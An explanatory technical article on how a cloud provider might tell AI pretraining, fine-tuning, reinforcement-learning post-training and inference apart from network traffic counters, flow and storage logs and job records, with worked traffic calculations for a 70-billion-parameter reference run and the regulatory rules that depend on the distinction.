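# How a cloud provider can tell AI training from inference and fine-tuning by network traffic and job records

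## What the provider can see and what it wants to tell apart

Developers of AI models often rent their hardware, mainly AI accelerators, which are chips such as NVIDIA's H100 that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. A cloud provider owns thousands of these chips, houses them in data centers and joins them with fast networks. Customers bring their own code and data, which the provider ordinarily does not inspect. But it does keep records of how its machines behave, such as how many bytes cross each network port, which servers a customer holds and for how long, and how much those servers write to storage.

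A provider can often infer from such records what kind of work a customer is doing. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators together for weeks, and they exchange data every few seconds. Answering users' questions with a finished model consists of many smaller, mostly independent tasks. A signature is a measurable pattern that is more common in one kind of work than in others. Providers already use such patterns to tune their services. Regulators care about them because some rules apply to training above a certain size but not to other uses of the same chips.

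### Four kinds of work on the same chips

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in a cycle called the training step. In the forward pass, the network takes in a batch of examples, usually text, and runs it through its layers to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). Comparing the predictions with the real text yields the loss, a single number that measures how wrong they were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The result is the gradient, which holds one number per weight. Last comes the optimizer update, which in its simplest form is

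w ← w − η·g

where w is a weight, g its gradient and η a small constant, the learning rate. The backward pass is the expensive part: Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put it at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. When many accelerators share the work, each computes a gradient from different examples, and they have to combine these before the update. That exchange puts traffic on the network at every step.

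Pretraining runs this cycle on a very large dataset, either from random weights or as a long continuation of an earlier run. For example, suppose a customer trains a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 70 billion weights for 30 days on 2,048 H100s. The accelerators work as 256 groups of eight, each holding a full copy of the model. If a step takes 5 seconds, the run repeats the cycle about 518,000 times.

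Fine-tuning runs the same cycle on a smaller dataset, starting from a model that already works. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full fine-tuning and pretraining use the same arithmetic in each step but differ in scale and duration.

Inference is the forward pass alone. The model produces outputs, and its weights are the same afterwards as before.

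Reinforcement-learning post-training mixes generation with training. The model produces rollouts, which are outputs or sequences of actions, and a program or another model scores them. A backward pass and an update then change the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. The training accelerators send the new weights to the ones generating rollouts, and the cycle repeats. At a given moment most of the machines may be doing inference, even though the job is training a model.

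So the clearest test is whether the weights change. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) considers monitoring the region of the accelerator's memory that holds the weights, which could tell training from inference because training has to overwrite them. It rates this as not currently possible, so a provider has to judge from side effects.

### Points of observation

Accelerators exchange data over two kinds of network, which the provider has to measure in different ways. The scale-up domain is the group of accelerators that share a very fast private interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, within one server or, in newer systems, one rack. The scale-out fabric is the switched network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, that joins the servers or racks. In a common eight-accelerator H100 server, each chip can send about 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours over NVLink and about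 50 gigabytes a second out through its network card. The data center's switches are part of the scale-out fabric, so traffic that stays inside the scale-up domain never reaches them. To measure that traffic, the provider has to read counters on the accelerators or on the interconnect's own switches.

Every switch port and network card on the scale-out fabric counts the bytes it sends and receives. These hardware counters matter because large AI jobs generally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without the processor, so the operating system's ordinary traffic statistics can miss this traffic. Monitoring software reads the counters at intervals, and the difference between two readings gives only the average rate over the interval. In the example run, a 60-second interval covers twelve training steps. If each card sends at its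 full 400 gigabits a second for half a second in every five, the average is 40 gigabits a second, the same as for a steady flow at a tenth of full speed. The average therefore hides the bursts, which are the most telling sign of synchronous training. Reading the counters every second would reveal the five-second rhythm, but not the detailed shape of each burst.

A flow record summarizes one exchange between two machines, giving their addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets. Switches often build these records from a sample of packets, and cloud logging services commonly group them over a minute or more, so they too are poor at timing. They are useful for showing which servers exchange data and whether a cluster's traffic stays among its own machines or goes out to the internet. Providers also meter traffic into and out of a cluster, and sometimes bill for it.

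Storage logs can be more detailed. They may record the time and size of each request, the machine that made it, and whether it was a read or a write. This helps the provider spot checkpoints, the saved copies of the training state from which a run can restart, if the customer saves them to the provider's storage and not to disks inside the rented servers. None of these records contains the data itself, which the provider doesn't need. A record might show, for example, that a server wrote 50 gigabytes at 14:05.

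The last source is the record of which customer had which machines. A provider sees the customer's job queue only if it runs the scheduler, the software that decides which job starts on which machines and when. It does this in a managed training service, where it can log every job's size, start, end and restarts. Many large customers instead rent whole servers and run their own scheduler, so the provider knows only which machines it allocated and for how long. Those records can be very coarse. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill on-demand servers in units from seconds to hours, and reserved ones in units from days to months. A six-month reservation produces the same billing record whether the customer used it to train one model or five hundred.

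Software inside the server can also read how busy each accelerator is, how much power it draws and how fast it moves data through memory. Rahman and Tajdari built their detector on nine such readings, taken once a second. Whether a provider can get them depends on the kind of rental. In a virtualized server, the provider's own software runs beneath the customer's. In a bare-metal rental, the customer controls all the software, and Heim and colleagues describe accelerator readings as difficult to collect there. The provider still controls its network, though, and network and allocation records matter so much because they remain available even in bare-metal rentals, where the provider has the least access.

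### Classification and accounting

Heim and colleagues developed the standard scheme in AI governance for using such records. It combines workload classification, which identifies the kind of work a customer is running, with compute accounting, which measures how much computation that work used. The scheme sorts workloads into design (small experiments), training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, an awkward grouping by 2026 because the two can look quite different from outside.

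They sort the technical records that a provider can draw on into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster level | Power draw, bandwidth between servers | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node level | Accelerator utilization, memory bandwidth | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |

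Beyond these lie the code, the data and the training settings, which providers do not collect and by design cannot normally inspect.

For classification, they suggest starting with the billing record. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network is much likelier than others to be planning large-scale training, and the length of the rental shows whether a run of a given size was even possible. The finer records come in after that. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to stand out in four ways:

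- It would use tens of thousands of accelerators.
- The accelerators' throughput would stay fairly constant over time.
- Traffic within and between servers would follow the patterns of known ways of splitting a model across chips.
- Little data would pass to or from outside networks while the run lasted.

These are reasoned expectations, not measurements from a frontier run. The industry evidence comes from six interviews with large and small commercial compute providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviewees said that providers often already collect this kind of data and use it to understand and optimize customers' workloads. This supports the claim that the records exist, but does not establish that anyone can use them to sort customers reliably.

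Under one proposed procedure, a provider would list the few hardware configurations on which frontier training is practical, gather labelled examples of different workloads on each, and build a classifier from these examples by setting thresholds or training a model. Customers who use those configurations would declare what they intend to run. The provider would use the classifier to check the declarations, and people would follow up on doubtful cases.

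Heim and colleagues also warn against trusting the published accuracy figures. The best known at the time was 95%, from a classifier trained on accelerator readings from an MIT computing cluster. It measured how well the classifier told apart AI workloads with ten different model architectures, not how well it told training from inference, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports it as accuracy in identifying training. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled workloads themselves, with more uniform software and fewer hardware configurations than a commercial cloud would have. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. If a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are reportable training runs, a 5% false-alarm rate means wrongly flagging about 50 of the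 other 990.

Compute accounting is easier, because an upper bound is often enough. The theoretical version multiplies the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilization. One estimate is that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That looks like more time than needed, since the H100's published peak is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and at the same utilization the cluster would finish in about two months. The 2,048-chip example run could not exceed roughly 5 × 10^24 operations even if every chip ran at its peak throughout, so the billing record is enough to rule it out as a 10^26 run. An empirical version replaces the assumed utilization with measurements from the chips, their power supply or the network.

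The total computation covers everything the customer did, and the provider can divide it among workloads only by classifying them. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computation. A customer could split a training run between two providers and stay under the reporting threshold at each, but the cluster would still have to run at the speed of a reportable run.

### Rules that turn on the distinction

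The rule that did most to motivate this work, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, was rescinded in January 2025, according to Rahman and Tajdari. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report when a foreign customer trained a model of that size. Commerce proposed such a rule on 29 January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), it would require US providers of rented infrastructure and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their products for large AI training.

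That rule has never taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule still has a slight chance, because it rests only partly on the rescinded order. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the rest to a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, and the government has extended the underlying national emergency to April 2027. Ansari overstates the evidence in writing that Executive Order 14110 showed cloud-provider reporting to be operationally feasible, because the rule that would have tested it was only proposed.

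The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and attaches extra duties to it. As Ansari notes, the compute figures come from the developers, and there is no independent technical check on them. International agreements would need such a check even more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include among their conditions that inspectors can account for how known AI data centers are used.

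The newest US rule relies mainly on the customer's identity and the amount of capacity. It is an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a license requirement for advanced chips bound for any data center that gives companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The example run is more than double the threshold.

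The kind of work still matters in two parts of this rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for restricted companies. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Anyone who relies on the exemption has to report it to BIS, so a data center operator has a practical reason to know whether machines rented for a recommender system are running one.

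## Network traffic of a synchronous training step

Of the four kinds of work, network traffic is easiest to calculate for pretraining, because it depends almost entirely on the model size, the batch size and how the developer divides the job. In synchronous training, the usual method, all the accelerators work on the same step, and none starts the next until they have exchanged their gradients.

### Three ways to divide the job

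A large model does not fit on one accelerator. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, while 100 billion parameters (weights) take up 200 GB at two bytes each. Training also has to store gradients and intermediate results. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, puts the total at four to ten times the size of the weights. Developers therefore divide the job in three ways, which they usually combine.

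Data parallelism makes several complete copies of the model, or replicas, and gives each one different examples. Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer among several accelerators, which must combine their partial results before the next operation. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a block of consecutive layers, so a batch passes through the accelerators in sequence.

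Nearly all the resulting traffic consists of gradients and activations. A gradient has one value per parameter, so its size is

P × s bytes

where P is the number of parameters and s the number of bytes per value, commonly 2. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. They contain d numbers for every token, where d is the model's hidden width. A batch of B sequences, each T tokens long, therefore produces

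B × T × d × s bytes

of activations at every layer. Avesani and colleagues work through a small model of the GPT-2 type, with 128 million parameters, a width of 768 and a batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its gradient is 256 MB, and its activations are 50 MB per layer. Doubling the batch would double the activations and leave the gradient as it was.

### The cost of an all-reduce

Both data and tensor parallelism rely on the all-reduce, which adds together the tensors (arrays of numbers) held by a group of accelerators and gives every member the sum. In the simplest method, each of n accelerators would send its whole tensor, of M bytes, to all the others. That is (n − 1) × M bytes per accelerator, or 255 times the size of the tensor in a group of 256.

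The ring all-reduce is far cheaper. The accelerators form a logical ring, and each cuts its tensor into n equal chunks. In the first phase, the reduce-scatter, every accelerator passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After n − 1 rounds each accelerator has one chunk that contains the complete sum. In the second phase, the all-gather, these finished chunks travel round the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. Each round moves M/n bytes per accelerator, so each one sends

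2 × (n − 1)/n × M bytes

in total. That is 1.75 M for a group of 8 and almost exactly 2 M for a group of 256. The cost per accelerator hardly depends on the size of the group, which is why the method works for very large ones.

A tree all-reduce moves the same total data as a ring but spreads it unevenly across the accelerators. They send their tensors up a tree, adding as they go, and the sum travels back down. In a binary tree, an accelerator at the bottom sends M bytes, while one in the middle sends M upward and 2M downward. The tree needs about 2 log₂ n rounds, or 16 for a group of 256, against 510 for the ring. It suits small tensors, for which starting each round takes longer than moving the data. A communication library, most often NVIDIA's NCCL, usually chooses between the two. The customer's software loads this library, and the provider does not control it.

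Avesani and colleagues also measured gradient exchange on a small cluster with one GPU in each machine and 10 Gb/s links between them. If the gradient was 256 MB, as in their worked example, the ring formula predicts 205, 307 and 351 milliseconds for two, four and seven machines. They measured 170, 250 and 340 milliseconds, so the formula is close for seven machines. The measured times for two and four machines are shorter than the links would need to carry that much data, perhaps because part of the exchange ran during the backward pass and was not timed.

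### One step from start to finish

In the reference run, each of the 256 replicas occupies one server. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among the server's eight H100s, so each holds one eighth of the 70 billion parameters. The activation calculation assumes 80 layers, a hidden width of 8,192 and eight sequences of 4,096 tokens per replica in each step, which are ordinary values for a model of this size.

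The step begins when the servers load the next batch of text, usually over a separate storage network. The batch for the whole cluster is 8.4 million tokens, or about 34 MB at four bytes per token, which is so little traffic that a provider would hardly notice it.

During the forward pass, data parallelism generates no traffic because the replicas don't need to exchange data. Tensor parallelism generates heavy traffic because its basic form needs two all-reduces per layer, each over the layer's full activations (537 MB here). If the run also used pipeline parallelism, the accelerators at the end of each block of layers would send those 537 MB to the next block.

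In the backward pass, the accelerators perform two more all-reduces per layer and send another 537 MB across any pipeline boundary in the opposite direction. The data are now gradients with respect to the activations, and these gradients are the same size as the activations.

Over the whole step, tensor parallelism makes each H100 send about 300 GB to its seven neighbours. NVLink could move that in about 0.7 seconds, but a 400 Gb/s network card would need 6 seconds, longer than the step. Developers therefore generally keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the provider cannot observe its traffic from the network switches.

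The gradient exchange comes next, and it has to leave the server, because the other replicas are on other machines. Each H100 has gradients for 8.75 billion parameters, or 17.5 GB at two bytes per value. The 256 accelerators that hold the same eighth of the model, one in each server, carry out an all-reduce among themselves. Each of them sends

2 × 255/256 × 17.5 GB ≈ 35 GB

through its own network card, which takes about 0.7 seconds at full speed. That is 14% of the 5-second step. All 2,048 cards together send about 71 TB, some two million times as much as the text that the cluster loaded for the step. Packet headers add a few percent to this, and congestion or a slow machine would lengthen the burst.

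Finally, each accelerator updates its own weights without using the network, and the next step begins. Averaged over the whole step, each accelerator sends 7 GB/s, or 56 Gb/s.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The reference model is dense, but many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain multiple smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The experts are usually on different accelerators, so tokens travel to their experts and back through an all-to-all operation, in which every accelerator sends different data to every other one.

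With p accelerators in the group, K experts per token and an even load, each accelerator sends about

K × (p − 1)/p × B × T × d × s bytes

in each all-to-all. Every such layer needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For their GPT-2-sized example, with eight accelerators and one expert per token, Avesani and colleagues arrive at about 44 MB per all-to-all and 175 MB per layer. If all twelve layers worked this way, each accelerator would send 2.1 GB for every mini-batch, compared with about 450 MB for one all-reduce of the gradient.

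If the group spans more than one server, this traffic crosses the switches during both the forward and backward passes. It is less regular than the rest because the router picks experts according to the text, so some experts receive more tokens than others.

| Form of division | What moves | When | Between which accelerators | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, P × s | Once per step | Those holding the same part of the model in every replica | Between servers |
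| Tensor parallelism | Activations, B × T × d × s | Four times per layer | Those sharing a layer | Inside the server |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, B × T × d × s | Once in each direction per boundary | Neighbouring blocks of layers | Often between servers |
| Mixture of experts | Activations of the tokens sent to other accelerators | Four times per expert layer | Every pair in the group | Inside the server or between servers |

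### The pattern on the wire

The gradient exchange is periodic because every step does the same arithmetic on a batch of the same size. It starts on all the accelerators at nearly the same moment, since no replica can update its weights before it has the sum from all the others, so one slow machine delays all the others. The flows are few and very large because a single tensor of many gigabytes goes through a few connections. In a ring of 256, each chunk is 68 MB. Each accelerator keeps the same partners throughout the job because the software assigns the groups when the job starts. In the reference run, the third accelerator in one server exchanges gradients only with the third accelerator in each of the other servers.

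*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) recorded this pattern packet by packet, though for a much smaller model. The experiments trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, on hosts without GPUs, connected by a 100 Gb/s switch. Its gradient is 102 MB at four bytes per value. In one experiment, three hosts sent their gradients to a fourth, which added them up. A step took about 2.5 seconds, so the gradients alone would average 326 Mb/s per host. The measured average was around 340 Mb/s, so the P × s formula accounts for nearly all the traffic.

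The recording shows a cluster of bursts in each backward pass and almost no traffic in each forward pass. Within a cluster, the rate starts high and falls in steps because ResNet-50's largest layers are at its end, and the backward pass reaches them first. The busiest 5-millisecond window carried about 60 times the average traffic. When four hosts used a ring all-reduce instead, each host sent six bursts per layer, matching the 2 × (n − 1) rounds that a ring all-reduce takes with n hosts. The chunks were a quarter of the size, and the peak-to-average ratio fell below 40 for windows longer than 3 milliseconds.

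Those ratios come from slow processors that left the network idle most of the time. Luangsomboon and colleagues expected GPUs to make the traffic burstier, because faster arithmetic makes communication the bottleneck. The bursts are larger on GPUs, but they also take up more of the step. In the reference run, the network card's full speed is only about seven times its average rate, so the peak-to-mean ratio cannot exceed about seven.

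Meta and Alibaba both presented evidence from large production networks in August 2024 at SIGCOMM, the main academic conference on computer networks. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that Meta built for training. In a summary for engineers, Meta (2024) lists three traits that made the traffic hard to balance across the network's links. The flows are few, and their pattern is usually repetitive and predictable. They switch on and off on a scale of milliseconds. They are also "elephant flows", which carry very large amounts of data, and a single flow can use the full speed of a network card during a burst.

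Alibaba reported much the same from HPN, the network it designed for training language models. According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference summary, ordinary cloud computing generates millions of small flows, typically below 10 Gb/s, while training produces a few periodic bursts on each host, at rates such as 400 Gb/s. In *AICN Clarification*, a presentation to an Ethernet standards group, Lyu (2024) quotes the Alibaba paper as reporting that a training server has very few connections, while a general cloud instance typically has hundreds of thousands.

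This caused enough trouble that both companies changed their networks. Switches normally choose a path for each flow using a hash, a number computed from the flow's addresses. The load evens out across thousands of small flows, but when there are only a few 400 Gb/s flows, two can easily land on the same link while another stays empty. Alibaba built a flatter network that connects 15,000 GPUs with fewer layers of switches, so there are fewer paths to choose from. By January 2025 it had been in production for over a year, and *HPN* (Qian, Zhai and Cao, 2025) reports that it speeds up training by more than 14.9%. Meta first tried a standard congestion-control method, then dropped it and managed congestion in the communication library instead. In a rented cluster, the customer's software would then control the shape of the bursts.

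These are operators' descriptions of their own traffic, and two companies with different networks agree on them. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a new data-center network, likewise calls training traffic deterministic and traditional data-center traffic random. But all of these sources compare training with ordinary cloud traffic. It is harder to distinguish training from large-model inference on the same kind of server.

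Ordinary monitoring shows less than these descriptions suggest. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe an 800-H100 cluster run by the Japanese company SAKURA internet, where a project continued the pretraining of two models of about 70 billion parameters. They read the network cards' byte counters every 60 seconds. In a 64-server job, the busiest port reached 22.6 GB a second, counting both directions, out of a maximum of 100. The reference run would show about 14 on the same measure. In a 32-server job, six ports reached 18.9 GB a second and the other two only about 8, so training does not always spread traffic evenly across a server's cards.

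Production monitoring reads hardware counters too infrequently to measure the bursts properly. In *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who operate training clusters with up to 24,000 GPUs, note that the counters are read on a scale of seconds, while most collective operations finish within milliseconds or even microseconds. They solved this by timing each RDMA transfer inside the communication library. A provider can do the same if it supplies its customers' library, but not if it only rents out the machines.

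### Overlap, accumulation and sharding

The reference run as described sends all its gradients in one block after the backward pass. Real software often starts earlier, because the backward pass finishes the last layer's gradient first and the accelerators can exchange it while they compute the next one. This overlap saves time without changing the number of bytes sent.

Sending each layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass computes them spreads out the burst. If the forward pass takes a third of the 5-second step and the backward pass two thirds, the 35 GB can be sent over 3.3 seconds, at an average of only 84 Gb/s, about a fifth of the network card's full speed. A counter read once a second would show a broad, low hump every five seconds instead of a sharp spike. At a finer scale, each layer's share may still go out at full speed.

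Gradient accumulation leaves less time to spread out the exchange. When a batch is too large for an accelerator's memory, the developer splits it into mini-batches, runs the forward and backward passes on each in turn, and adds up the gradients locally. The accelerators exchange only the total. In the GPT-2-sized example, one accelerator processes 16 mini-batches per weight update, and eight accelerators process two each. The exchange can overlap only with the last backward pass, because the gradients are not final before then. With four mini-batches in the reference run's 5-second step, that pass takes only about 0.8 seconds. The 0.7 seconds of traffic nearly fill it, so the traffic spikes again.

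Accumulation can also make bursts less frequent. If the developer keeps each mini-batch at full size and adds three more, the step lasts 20 seconds instead of 5, and the same 35 GB is sent a quarter as often. Tensor and pipeline traffic does not become less frequent, because each mini-batch has its own activations. Some training methods exchange gradients or weights far less often, only after many steps.

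A third variation saves memory. In plain data parallelism, every replica keeps a full copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records. Methods such as ZeRO and fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divide this state among the accelerators and collect the pieces when needed. The versions of ZeRO that divide less of the state send about as much data as an ordinary all-reduce. The version that also divides the gradients updates the weights between the two phases of the all-reduce, so the reference run would show two bursts of about 17 GB instead of one of 35 GB.

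The strongest versions, ZeRO-3 and FSDP, also divide the weights. The accelerators then have to gather weights before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, and distribute the gradients afterwards. Avesani and colleagues put the total traffic at about 1.5 times that of standard data parallelism. Dividing the weights across the reference run's 256 replicas would therefore raise traffic per accelerator from 35 to about 52 GB per step. The forward pass would also produce traffic, so a detector that looked for the long quiet gap in the ResNet-50 recordings would miss such a run.

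### Whether gradient traffic dominates

Descriptions of training often treat the gradient exchange as the only network traffic that matters. Luangsomboon and colleagues write that it dominates the traffic and that everything else is negligible. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that exchanging gradients can raise communication to over 90% of training time.

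Gradients were the only data that hosts exchanged when training ResNet-50, because every host held the entire model. In the reference run, gradients also make up most of the traffic through the network switches. But activations make up most of the total traffic, since each H100 sends more than eight times as much activation data over NVLink as gradient data over the network. When a replica spans several servers, activations can outweigh gradients on the network too.

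The profile that shows this comes from a benchmark in which Konishi and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 32 SAKURAONE servers. The 256 accelerators formed four replicas of 64. Each replica had 16 pipeline stages, and tensor parallelism divided each stage among four accelerators. The setup also used six "virtual" pipelines, so each stage held six separate slices of the model instead of one block. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each of the 96 slices (16 × 6) was a single layer, and the activations had to move to the next stage after every layer.

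On the profiled accelerator, sending and receiving activations between pipeline stages took 91.2% of the running time of communication kernels (programs that run on the accelerator). The all-reduce of gradients took 3.8%, and the tensor-parallel operations, which stayed on NVLink, took the remaining 5%. On 64 servers, with eight replicas instead of four, pipeline transfers took 89.1% and the all-reduce of gradients took 4.6%.

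These shares measure time on one accelerator in the first pipeline stage, not bytes, and other stages may differ. Pipeline transfers in particular can take a long time while little data moves, for example when the accelerator on the other end is late, because NCCL's send and receive kernels occupy part of the accelerator until the whole transfer has finished, as Zhang and colleagues found.

A rough count of the bytes gives a smaller gap. It assumes the benchmark's usual sequences of 2,048 tokens and two bytes per value. GPT-3 has a hidden width of 12,288 and each replica processes 256 sequences per step, so each layer outputs 12.9 GB of activations per replica, or 3.2 GB for each of the four accelerators that share a stage. An accelerator in the first stage sends activations forward six times and activation gradients back five times, which comes to about 35 GB per step. It holds one sixty-fourth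 of the parameters, with a gradient of 5.5 GB, and sends about 8 GB in a ring all-reduce among four replicas.

Pipeline traffic is therefore about four times as large as gradient traffic, or twice as large if the gradients use four bytes per value. In kernel time, the ratio was 24. Gradients are the smaller part by either measure because the model is spread over many accelerators, which shrinks the gradient that each one holds, and because each replica has a large batch that crosses a boundary after every layer. In the reference run, by contrast, a single pipeline boundary would carry about half a gigabyte in each direction per step, compared with 35 GB of gradients per card.

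The GPT-3 benchmark's network traffic would also look different. The profiler recorded 81.7% of the step as computation, 16.4% as communication and 1.9% as idle time, with 72.3% of communication time overlapping computation. The first three shares add up to 100%, so the 16.4% probably counts only the communication that did not overlap. If so, some communication was in progress for nearly 60% of the step.

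At the reported speed, a step took about 11.6 seconds. The model processed two sequences at a time, which divides the pipeline traffic into pieces of about 25 MB. Each accelerator in the first stage would send roughly 1,400 of these pieces per step, one every 8 milliseconds on average, and each piece takes only half a millisecond to send at full link speed. The 8 GB gradient exchange would fill the link for less than 0.2 seconds per step. A detector designed to find one large burst per step would therefore target the gradient exchange, which is the smaller part of this run's traffic.

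## Network traffic of serving a model

The timing of serving traffic depends on when users send requests, whereas the timing of pretraining traffic depends on the training software. Following one request through the data center shows which parts of the serving traffic are small and which are large.

### One request from prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends an 8,000-token prompt to a service that runs a 70-billion-parameter model on eight-GPU H100 servers. The request arrives from the internet over the front-end network. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which ordinary network cards in each server carry requests, storage traffic and management traffic, and a separate 400 Gb/s RDMA card for each GPU connects it to GPUs in other servers. A provider can therefore measure user traffic separately from traffic between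 GPUs.

A load balancer passes the request to a server, which handles it in two phases. Prefill runs the whole prompt through the model and produces the first token of the answer. Decode generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each with its own forward pass. The server sends each token to the user as soon as it is ready.

To generate a token, the model's attention layers look back at all the earlier tokens through two vectors for each, a key and a value. The server stores these vectors so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, give its size per token as

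2 × L × H × w × s bytes

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values within a layer), w the width of each head and s the number of bytes per value. The 2 counts the key and the value. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head width of 128 and 2 bytes per value, which gives 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. The cache for the 8,000-token prompt takes up 2.6 GB.

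At four bytes a token, the text of the prompt is 32 KB, some 80,000 times smaller than its cache. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that Alibaba's serving system of the same name processed hundreds of trillions of input and output tokens a day as of September 2026. Every 100 trillion tokens a day averages 37 Gb/s of plain text, less than a tenth of what one RDMA card can carry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a streaming service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, so a 500-token answer leaves the data center as roughly 100 KB.

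GPUs send each other much more activation data during prefill than during a decode step. The model's weights alone take up 140 GB, so it needs at least two H100s. If it runs on all eight GPUs in a server, with the same two all-reduces per layer as in the forward pass of training, each GPU sends about 37 GB over NVLink while the server processes the prompt. In a decode step for 64 simultaneous requests, each GPU sends only about 0.3 GB.

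The work is also irregular. Requests arrive in bursts and vary widely in length. After each decode step, the server removes completed requests and adds new ones, so the batch can change many times a second. A training job, in contrast, usually processes the same number of tokens in every step.

### Models that fit in one server

If each replica of the model fits in one server, the activations and the KV cache stay on that server. The reference cluster would then run 256 independent copies, and its RDMA cards would carry almost no traffic after the servers loaded the weights. Pretraining on the same machines would move 71 TB between servers every five seconds. The provider can tell the two workloads apart by reading traffic counters once a minute.

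Recommender systems have long been an exception. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, divides a model's parameters among many machines called parameter servers. To answer a request, a worker fetches the parameters it needs from several servers at once over RDMA. One production measurement covered 300 parameter servers and 124 workers.

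Training workers fetch parameters in the same way but also send a stream of updates back to the parameter servers, so the direction of the traffic helps distinguish training from serving. The fetches are small, from kilobytes to megabytes. A data center operator checking whether a customer really runs a recommender system, as the BIS exemption may require, could look for many such fetches from a fixed set of servers.

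### Prefill and decode on separate servers

Large language models have since become an exception too, because many operators now run prefill and decode on different servers. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic at once, so the chip's calculation speed limits it. Decode does little arithmetic per step but has to read the entire KV cache from the accelerator's memory for every token, which adds up to about 1.3 TB for a 500-token answer to the 8,000-token prompt. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that decode works best with fast memory and quick scheduling, while prefill benefits from large batches.

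*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI, which runs the Kimi chatbot, calls this separation the standard architecture for large-scale serving. DeepSeek also uses it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third group of machines that encodes images before prefill.

The prefill server now has to send the KV cache to the decode server. If its eight GPUs each hold an eighth of the 2.6 GB, their network cards can send it in about 7 milliseconds. The transfer takes much longer for longer prompts and larger models. For a 100,000-token prompt to Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues calculate a cache of 48 GB, which would occupy a 400 Gb/s link for almost a second.

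These transfers are elephant flows, and they can collide on one link just as the training flows at Meta and Alibaba did. In a simulated 16-GPU cluster serving a small model, Lin and colleagues cut the average transfer time by up to 27% by having the servers choose paths that avoided each other. A provider can therefore no longer identify training just from a few very large flows on the RDMA network.

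A KV-cache transfer still differs from a gradient exchange in several ways.

| | Gradient exchange in the reference run | KV-cache transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 35 GB per card, the same at every step | About 0.33 MB per prompt token, so it varies with the prompt |
| Direction | Every card sends as much as it receives | From prefill servers to decode servers |
| Timing | Every 5 seconds, on all 2,048 cards together | During or just after the prefill of each request |
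| Partners | Fixed for the whole job | The scheduler chooses a decode server, often for each request |

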